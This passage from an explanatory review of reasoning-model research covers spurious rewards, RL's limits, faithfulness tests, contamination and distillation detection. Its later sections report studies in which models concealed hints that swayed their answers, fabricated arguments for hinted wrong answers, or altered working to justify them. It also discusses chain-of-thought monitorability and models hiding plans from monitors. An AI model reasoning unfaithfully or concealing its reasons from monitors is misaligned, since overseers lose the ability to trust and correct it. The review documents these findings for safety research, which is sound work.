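The jump occurred during mid-training, when Ettinger and colleagues added reasoning traces, but Kou and colleagues can tie it only to that stage, not to particular documents. RL then multiplied the word's frequency, but this depended on the training recipe, since a different version of GRPO applied to the same base model did not increase it.

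RL also changed how Olmo 3 used words like "wait" and "hmm". Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether it soon wrote such a word. After RL, these words distinguished errors from correct steps better, but the model also wrote them more readily in general. RL therefore made a habit from earlier training more frequent and somewhat more useful.

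Counting specific words can miss reconsideration that is phrased differently, so some researchers have language models label the behavior instead. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used GPT-4o for this, with a list adapted from Gandhi and colleagues. Kou and colleagues found that such judges can show the opposite trend from human labelers, so this evidence is less reliable than it looks.

### Random and wrong rewards

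If RL mostly strengthens existing habits, it might work even when the reward carries no information about the right answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO under several rewards and measured how its accuracy on 500 MATH problems changed from the initial 49.4%.

| Reward | Responses that earn 1 point | Gain in points |
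|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the model's most common answer before RL | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those matching a label chosen because it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The wrong labels were incorrect answers that the model itself often gave. Many were close to the true value, so rewarding them could still favor largely correct reasoning. The random reward was unrelated to correctness, and it still produced almost three quarters of the normal gain.

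Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random or incorrect rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended. On that test, the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Before RL, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and wrote the output it expected. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. With random rewards, the share containing code eventually rose to 95.6%. Averaged across the rewards, 58.3% of the accuracy gain came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

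The team then induced the habit directly by making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no effective habit of reasoning in code. When the team withheld the reward from responses with Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect reward still helped on MATH, so code reasoning wasn't the only useful habit.

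With correct rewards, by contrast, the model used code more at first, then gradually less as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something real from those rewards.

The prompt also affects scores. Liu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on the same problems with its usual prompt template, 69.0% with no template and 0% with R1's template. Random-reward RL brought the model to about 71%, so removing the template raised the score nearly as much as 300 steps of training. The two teams' test settings may have differed, but their scores with the usual template were close. A large gain after RL may therefore be partly due to a starting prompt that suited the model badly.

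### Why would a random reward help?

A random reward should strengthen a habit as often as it weakens it. In the revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to the same GRPO limit that held back rare words like "wait" in MiniMax's training. The limit lets habits that are already common become more common. Without it, the score rose or fell by chance from run to run.

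Contamination is a rival explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had memorized many benchmark questions. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model, while random and incorrect rewards gave no stable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that random and incorrect rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

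Chen et al., in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer a third explanation, that random rewards harm a strong model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They found that random rewards could help even without contamination. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that the studies differ in their prompts, models and limits, and describes the question as open.

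Olmo 3 is useful for checking the contamination account because its training data are public. Ettinger and colleagues trained it with random rewards and saw no gain on any benchmark, as we would expect under that account if the model hadn't memorized the tests.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern when they applied reinforcement learning to versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in pretraining and mid-training. They used newly generated school mathematics problems, which the model could not have memorized. For versions saved early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. For those saved later in pretraining, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. From mid-training on, some runs with random rewards also made large gains.

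To separate the effect of the starting model from that of its answers, the team trained two versions, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. When both trained on responses written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs and never finished above 9.5%. The later version gained an average of 4.5 points, and its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. Chen et al.'s account can't explain this difference, because both versions learned from the same accidentally rewarded mistakes.

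In a further test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%, although the model saw no real problems during RL. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout. The model's earlier training seems to be the only plausible source of the large gain.

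These figures come from the best runs, and the average gains were much smaller. A check with only a few runs could miss the effect, so the flat result for Olmo 3 doesn't rule it out.

### When RL extends what a model can solve

Most of these experiments used little RL by the standards of large developers, as Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, points out in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. He accepts that RL on small budgets mostly draws out existing behavior, but expects larger runs to teach new behavior, as RL did in Go and chess. He guesses that training after pretraining took 1–3% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 and 10–30% for its successor o3.

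NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) supports the case for longer training. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The largest gains came on tasks the starting model did worst on. But the starting model had already been distilled from R1, so RL was building on reasoning learned from another model's traces.

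Problem difficulty also matters, because RL can reinforce a solution only after the model has written one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 98% chance of containing no success to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this scarcity of successes keeps standard RL within the base model's range. A curriculum that starts with easier problems could make successes on hard ones frequent enough to learn from.

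*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested the effect of difficulty directly. The researchers trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied RL with problems of different lengths and measured pass@128, counting a solution only if every step and the final answer were correct.

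On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, just as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128. This training also helped on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. RL on problems far beyond the base model's range didn't bring such gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one side of the debate had mostly been testing familiar mathematics and code, while the other had mostly been testing tasks that pretraining hardly covered.

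Their models also needed some exposure to a new context during pretraining before RL could extend their skills to it. RL failed to do this when simple problems set in that context made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less. At 1%, it succeeded, even on problems requiring 20 operations. Adding a mid-training stage on problems near the edge of the model's ability beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, with the same total compute. These results agree with Akter and colleagues' finding that early reasoning data still made a large difference after identical RL.

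### How a few worked examples can be enough

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) show how RL can turn rare examples of reasoning into a reliable method. Their task was parity, which here means finding the product of a row of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. Multiplying one number at a time is easy, but learning to compute the answer in a single step is extremely hard for neural networks. In the pretraining data, 25% of the examples showed the running product at every step, and the rest gave only the answer.

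The model learned both formats. When it sampled its responses, it wrote the steps about 25% of the time and answered those correctly. Otherwise it guessed, with a 50% chance of being right. Overall accuracy was therefore about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. But when it always chose the most probable token, it skipped the steps and did no better than chance, even after training on millions of examples.

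RL changed this almost immediately. Of every 100 sampled responses, on average 25 reach the right answer by writing out steps and 37.5 reach it by guessing. Training on these successes raises the share of responses with steps to 25 / 62.5, or 40%. Another round raises it to 57%, so the model writes the steps by default. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, and responses grew from one token to 50.

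Pass@k would barely change here, since the pretrained model could already solve nearly any problem in a few attempts. Yet RL turned a model that appeared to be guessing into one that was always right. But when RL began too early in pretraining, responses got longer and the model did not always learn the task. Tsilivis and colleagues report the same general behavior in multiplication and in Llama models fine-tuned on a mixture of short and long solutions.

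### Strengthening and discovery in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study both effects in one system. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made of possible continuations, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move in the solution.

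The models' pretraining loss on new human games predicted their pass@1 after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 after a little RL and 0.99 after much more. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster during RL. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat, which again matches the results of Yue and colleagues. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed a similar link between pretraining loss and results after RL.

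On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices. It also raised the probability of wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved.

If a model already makes a move in 4% of attempts before RL, the move isn't really new, since it would appear at least once in 64 attempts 93% of the time. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, a single attempt would contain all three only 0.0064% of the time, and 64 attempts would succeed about 0.4% of the time. RL could make each move likely enough for the model to find the whole solution. That chain of reasoning would be practically new, even though every step in it came from earlier training.

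## Do models use the reasoning tokens they write?

Models often use the reasoning tokens they write, heavily when a problem is too long to solve in one pass through the network and much less when they could have answered immediately. But a model can use its reasoning text and still leave out something else that influenced the answer, so whether it uses the text and whether the text is complete need separate tests.

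When a model writes 740 and 148 before answering 888, the text could be doing one of three things:

- The content carries the computation. The model reads 740 and 148 and adds them.
- The extra tokens help, whatever they say. A row of dots would have worked as well.
- The text has no effect. The model would have answered 888 anyway, and the steps are decoration or the vestigial leftovers that RL can preserve.

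The same model may do all three on different problems.

### Why writing steps adds computing power

A network with 40 layers can perform at most 40 successive rounds of processing before it produces a token. A longer question gives it more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. When the model reads back a token it has written, a result from the top layer becomes an input to the bottom layer, and another 40 rounds can build on it.

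Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much intermediate steps add to the abilities of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Without these steps, a transformer can't solve some fairly simple problems for inputs of every length, such as whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens), the transformer can do only slightly more. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can simulate any machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer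 can solve in polynomial time.

These results depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures about computation, and some assume a slightly idealized transformer. They also concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may never find that setting.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked what a trained transformer can still do when its reasoning text is removed. In one task, the model reads a list of rotations applied to an object with 60 possible orientations and has to name the final orientation. For long enough lists, no fixed-depth network can do better than guessing in a single pass, however it was trained.

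Small transformers trained to write the orientation after every rotation answered correctly every time on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. RL that rewarded only the final answer didn't remove this dependence on written reasoning. Models trained that way on lists of 32 rotations scored 71% to 80% with their reasoning and under 2% without it.

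He and colleagues also trained models to answer without written steps, showing them the correct orientation at every position during training. A two-layer model could follow about 8 rotations, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. Extra layers can therefore replace written steps up to a point, and a large model may not need to write anything to solve a short problem.

One of their results doesn't follow from the theory. Models trained to write only some of the intermediate orientations, such as every second one, did no better than guessing. Combining two rotations should be easy for a four-layer network that can follow 30, so training probably failed to find a method the network could have carried out.

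### What each test can show

Researchers can't watch a large model's reasoning as directly as this, so they change the text and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) set out most of the standard tests. Turpin et al. introduced the planted-hint test the same year.

| Test | What the researcher does | What it can show | What can mislead |
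|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the trace short and asks for an answer | Whether the missing part mattered | The part that remains may already state the answer |
| Added mistake | Changes a step and lets the model continue | Whether the model uses that step | The model may notice the mistake and correct it |
| Filler | Replaces the trace with dots or other fixed text | Whether the content mattered | The unfamiliar format may itself lower accuracy |
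| Paraphrase | Rewrites the trace in other words | Whether the exact wording mattered | A paraphrase can change the meaning too |
| Planted hint | Adds a suggested answer to the question | Whether the trace mentions an influence on the answer | The model may use the rest of the trace without mentioning the hint |

Suppose a model works out 37 × 24 and someone changes one of its written steps, 37 × 4 = 148, to 158. If the model then answers 898, it must have used the altered number. If it still answers 888, it may have ignored the working or corrected the error, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence about whether the model uses its working than a changed one.

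To test whether models hide information in their choice of words, Lanham and colleagues paraphrased half the trace, which should have destroyed any such code. They found no sign that these codes were an important source of accuracy. The form of the reasoning can also affect how much a model relies on it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting a model's reasoning changed its answer much more often when the reasoning had broken the question into smaller questions.

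### Can filler do the work of reasoning?

Early tests suggested that extra tokens alone did not help ordinary models. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens before the answer than when answering immediately, and Wei and colleagues had found the same with a row of dots. Models pretrained with pause tokens did benefit from the extra tokens.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a model can learn to compute while reading dots. Their task was to decide whether a list of two-digit codes contains three whose first digits and second digits each add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 01, 73 and 36 qualify, because 0 + 7 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 6 both equal 10. A small Llama model with 34 million parameters solved the task perfectly when dots separated the question from the answer. Without dots it did badly, even with five times as many training steps.

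The dots work because the model can handle many pairs at once. At each dot it can add one pair of codes, then in the next layer look for a third code that completes the sum. No dot depends on the result from another, whereas each orientation in the rotation task depends on the one before. Since the dots are fixed in advance, they all go through the network in a single pass and add no depth.

Pfau and colleagues also found this skill hard to learn. The model learned it when the training data included written solutions that split the work into independent sums. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, weren't enough.

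More recent large models can use filler without special training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with reasoning switched off. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, with or without the numbers 1 to 100 as filler between question and answer. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the multiplications used four-digit numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

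| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 30 points on arithmetic, but its interface doesn't let users insert filler into a response, so its two scores may not be comparable. Baherwani and colleagues say the gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

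Filler may also help without giving the model extra computation on the question. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, the gain remained even when the filler positions couldn't access the question. The researchers suggest that filler can also shift the model's attention or change the positions of later tokens.

For other tasks, there is good evidence of real computation. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, where the model can process it after reading the question. The paper also describes transplanting the internal results that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had stored at the filler positions for one question into another. This swapped the answers, so those positions must have held information about the particular question.

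The evidence from filler tokens therefore partly supports the idea that extra tokens help regardless of their content, mainly on short problems or problems that split into independent parts. This effect can't explain why reasoning helps on long problems where each step depends on the previous one.

### Long reasoning and difficult problems

If a model wrote only as much as it needed, harder problems would produce longer traces. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes in *Performative Thinking?*. They measured each maze's difficulty exactly, by counting the operations that A*, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path, took to solve it.

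Researchers trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with the full record of the A* algorithm's search followed by the path. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces were roughly as long as A*'s. On some other kinds of maze, trace length no longer tracked difficulty. The model was also tested on 100 grids without walls, where it only had to move to the goal. It solved 5 of them, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

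Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data more than how much computation the problem needs. That is a good reason not to treat length as a measure of effort. But their model had learned a single task only by imitation, without RL, and had never seen an empty grid. The experiment also didn't test whether the model used its traces, and a model that relied on its search record would likely fail when the record went wrong.

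### When removing the reasoning costs most

Tests on existing reasoning models show much more directly that the text matters. He and colleagues let four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, finish their reasoning. They then replaced the reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 points, to between 13% and 33%. On the harder AIME exams, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points for 2024 and 69 points for 2025.

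The largest model kept the most accuracy on MATH without its reasoning, but it lost about as many points as smaller models did. It solved more problems immediately, but the number that needed written steps didn't go down.

Some of the loss could come from the unnatural format, since these models had learned to answer after real reasoning, not filler. Four ways of erasing the trace gave results within 11 points of each other, so one odd replacement is unlikely to have caused the drop. But all four made the models answer under conditions they hadn't been trained for.

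Results on the rotation task make it less likely that this explanation accounts for everything. He et al. described the task in words to Qwen3 models. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on lists of four rotations with full reasoning. With filler or no reasoning, no model scored above 3% on any list.

When Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 2024 AIME was truncated, its accuracy closely followed how often the remaining part already contained the answer.

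| Share of the trace kept | Correct answers | Problems where the kept part states the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Cutting off the last quarter of a trace may therefore test only whether the model has already written the answer where it can copy it. The same problem affects a test in which He and colleagues shuffled the sentences. Accuracy changed by at most 4.5 points, but the model had already worked out the answer before the shuffle and only had to find the sentence that stated it. The order could still have mattered while the model was working out the answer.

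### Does the reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models disclose the hints they use. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A, or hidden "metadata" containing an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Anthropic checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

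Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with RL on difficult mathematics and programming, expecting the model to rely more on its reasoning and so disclose more. The disclosure rate initially rose by 63% on one test and 41% on another, relative to its starting level. It then levelled off at rates of 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

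In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer. The reward depended on the answer, so it gave the models no incentive to disclose the hint.

Anthropic acknowledges that the models could answer these questions without much reasoning. A model can take a suggested letter from the prompt in one step, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. Emmons and colleagues found that models did write out their use of a hint when they had to calculate the answer from it. The researcher Arav Dhoot reproduced this result in eleven models. Disclosure therefore seems to depend partly on whether the model needs written steps to use the hint.

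Leaving out a hint also doesn't make the rest of the reasoning useless. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. This second test counts a trace as faithful if removing it changes the answer. The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A trace can fail one test and pass the other because they measure different things.

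Reasoning models still disclose a cue's influence more often than models that haven't been trained to reason. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* used similar cues and found that R1 described their influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. R1 scored 20 percentage points lower in Anthropic's study, which used a different set of cues, so these percentages shouldn't be read as fixed properties of a model.

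### Hints at each stage of Olmo 3's training

The Allen Institute released versions of Olmo 3 from several stages of training, and in July 2026 Dhoot used them to test when these habits appear. He selected 100 multiple-choice questions that the base model could usually answer and added a hint to each, in the form of metadata containing a wrong answer. He then collected 20 responses per question from the base model and from the model after each later stage (SFT, preference tuning and RL). Another model judged whether responses that followed the hint concealed its influence.

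The base model followed the hint in about one response in ten. SFT nearly doubled that rate, preference tuning lowered it slightly, and RL lowered it to below the base model's rate. The concealment rate was highest in the base model, fell to 43% after SFT, rose above 50% after preference tuning, and hardly changed during RL.

The base model's figure is misleading. In 85% of the responses counted as concealing, it produced very long text, often repeating the question, without addressing the metadata. In others it wrote its answer before the reasoning, or wrote no reasoning. The change between SFT and preference tuning is more informative. After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the metadata, and then gave the hinted answer anyway. After preference tuning, it more often altered a number or redefined a term so that its working led to the hinted answer.

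Dhoot also compared these responses with immediate answers. When the model reasoned before answering, his measure of unfaithful behavior was 0.11 lower after SFT and 0.13 lower after RL, so the reasoning text affected the model's answers. After preference tuning, it was 0.02 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This result is only weak support for his view that the preference-tuned model used its reasoning to justify the hint.

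Dhoot studied one family of models with one kind of hint, so other training recipes could produce a different pattern. But his results rule out a general rule that each later stage makes reasoning more honest, or that each makes it less honest. They also suggest looking at preference tuning, which people often overlook when they ask whether RL has affected a chain of thought. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* similarly reports evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful.

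### Does more training make reasoning harder to read?

For safety monitoring, it may be enough that the text lets someone predict what the model will do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this property monitorability and measures it with 13 evaluations. In each one, a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether a certain property is present, such as cheating or the influence of a hint. The basic score is

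monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. Flipping a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Tests that use hints need to account for the chance that a model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must be responsible for at least 60 of every 85 matching answers, or about 71%. A monitor gets full marks for catching the hint's influence if it flags at least that share of the matching answers. This avoids penalizing a trace for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

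Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions and answers. Guan and colleagues also followed two large RL runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. It mostly rose and fell with the number of reasoning tokens the models wrote. Two runs from one developer can't show what happens with other rewards or much more RL.

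To study pretraining, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, then gave them RL on the same tasks. A larger network does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning could be missing from the text. At equal ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to use the smaller model a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so the relationship between size and monitorability is uncertain.

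In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described a test of whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning text while solving problems, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time with instructions such as to reason about a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it.

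Larger models had somewhat better control over their reasoning, but control was worse when models reasoned for longer. It also fell by more than a factor of ten during an Olmo 3 model's RL training on mathematics. OpenAI finds low control reassuring because a model that can't avoid a word in its reasoning on request would probably also struggle to hide a plan from a monitor.

A less reassuring explanation is that models may never have learned to follow instructions about their reasoning, because doing so earns no reward if RL rewards only the answer. A developer could change that by deliberately or accidentally rewarding models that follow such instructions. The test also measures control over wording, not whether a model could produce a plausible argument that leaves out its real reason, as the models in Anthropic's reward experiment did.

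OpenAI's studies tested models that developers had replaced by late 2026. Size and RL affected control in opposite directions, so the March scores don't predict how larger models with more RL will behave. Newer models may also depend less on written reasoning. In Baherwani and colleagues' results from July 2026, GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the arithmetic problems with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. If that setting removed all reasoning tokens, which users of a closed model can't check, problems that needed written steps in one version no longer needed them a few versions later. A monitor would then have to rely on the model continuing to write out steps it could skip.

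## What can outsiders work out about a closed model's training?

Outsiders can often show that a model has already seen particular test questions, and sometimes which other model's outputs it learned from. They can rarely tell at which stage a developer added reasoning traces, or how it rewarded reasoning in RL. What they can learn depends largely on access. Anyone can collect a closed model's answers. With downloadable weights, researchers can also examine the probabilities a model assigns to text and have it generate text without a prompt. If the training data is published, they can search it. Researchers developed most of these methods on open models, because they need a known training history to check whether a method works.

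### Wording that points to a teacher

A model trained on the outputs of another model, its teacher, may pick up some of the teacher's style. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tested whether that style is enough to identify the teacher. They trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five larger models for summarizing, following instructions and answering questions. For question answering, the training text included the teacher's reasoning.

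Comparing the words or meaning of a student model's text with each candidate teacher's text identified the right teacher hardly more often than guessing. Comparing grammar worked better. A simple classifier that used the most common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb, picked the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

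The conditions were also favorable, because each student had a single teacher, which was always among the five candidates, and no later training obscured the teacher's style. A commercial reasoning model may have learned from several teachers and then gone through RL. If it writes "wait" the way R1 does, it could have learned this from R1, a model distilled from R1, or web pages that contain R1's traces. When a company hides the raw reasoning, as OpenAI does for its hosted models, outsiders can compare only the answers.

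### Answers that survive without reasoning

A model that has memorized the answer to a test question can often give it without writing out any reasoning. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test for memorization. When the model reasons in full, memorization is hidden because the model solves familiar and unfamiliar questions equally well. For example, Qwen2.5-Math solved 95.8% of a sample of GSM8K questions from its training data and 96.2% of new versions with different numbers.

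The researchers therefore have the models answer without writing out their reasoning. They start an open model's response with "The final answer is", and tell a closed model to write only the answer. They compare accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on rewritten ones that need the same steps. One original question is about six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, which makes 160 pages per book. The rewritten version has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, which makes 270 pages per notebook. A model that can do the calculation internally should be about equally accurate on both.

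A statistical test of the gap gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the model had no advantage on the originals. For p below about 0.37, Lan and colleagues convert it into a score:

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p), score = B / (B + 1).

B is the upper limit on how strongly the result could favor contamination over no contamination. If p is 0.01, B is about 8 and the score is 0.89. A score of 0.5 means no evidence.

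| Model and questions | Correct, new numbers (%) | Correct, original (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH training questions | 31.3 | 49.3 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH training questions | 20.4 | 37.3 | 1.000 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, MATH training questions | 17.0 | 22.1 | 0.992 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct, MATH training questions | 10.0 | 14.3 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 22.2 | 23.3 | 0.500 |
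| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 18.3 | 16.0 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4o, 500 MATH test questions | 32.9 | 38.0 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.1, 500 MATH test questions | 37.6 | 39.6 | 0.549 |

The first four models trained on the MATH training questions, according to their developers, so those high scores are correct. GSM1K appeared after the two models in the table had finished training, and the test correctly found no exposure to it. Lan and colleagues didn't give the Olmo models any questions known to be absent from the models' training data, so the Olmo check shows that the test can find real exposure in those models, but not how often it would wrongly report exposure.

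The test also detected training on paraphrased questions. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models on reworded questions with worked solutions, first with SFT and then with RL. Scores on the original versions of those questions were close to 1, while scores on a held-out half stayed between 0.50 and 0.64.

Lan and colleagues say their low score for GPT-5.1 is not a claim about its training data, and their results support that caution. On the same 500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math scored 0.520 when the test used accuracy, but above 0.998 when it used the probabilities the model gave to the correct answer. The researchers didn't have those probabilities for GPT-5.1, so they could have missed similar contamination. The test may also become less useful as models improve, because a model that solves nearly everything without written steps would do well on both versions, whatever its training data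 contained.

Even a high score gives little evidence about whether the model was trained on reasoning traces. It suggests that the model learned to connect certain questions with their answers, but the model could have learned this just as well from bare answers as from worked solutions.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Token probabilities make it much easier to identify a teacher, provided that an earlier version of the student is also available. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measured how much better the later version predicts each candidate teacher's text:

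score = loss under the earlier version − loss under the later version.

Suppose teacher A's text has an average loss per token of 0.9 under the earlier version and 0.6 under the later one, while teacher B's plainer text goes from 0.5 to 0.4. The later version predicts B's text better, but it has improved more on A's, by 0.3 compared with 0.1, so the method picks A.

The researchers tested this method on 19 models that they had distilled themselves, with four candidate teachers for each. The later version's loss alone identified the teacher in 29% of cases where the teacher was a Llama model, and in none where it was Qwen3-8B or gpt-oss-120b. Comparing the later version with the earlier one identified the teacher every time. The tests covered only models whose last stage of training was SFT on a single teacher's outputs. Developers of closed models also rarely provide the probabilities the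 method needs.

When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match among the candidates. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on traces from both QwQ and R1, so if QwQ did learn from R1, some of R1's patterns could have reached Olmo 3 both directly and through QwQ. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a related method that uses the probabilities of the student model's output tokens to look for the questions used in distillation. This method works less well for pretraining data.

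### Letting a model write without a question

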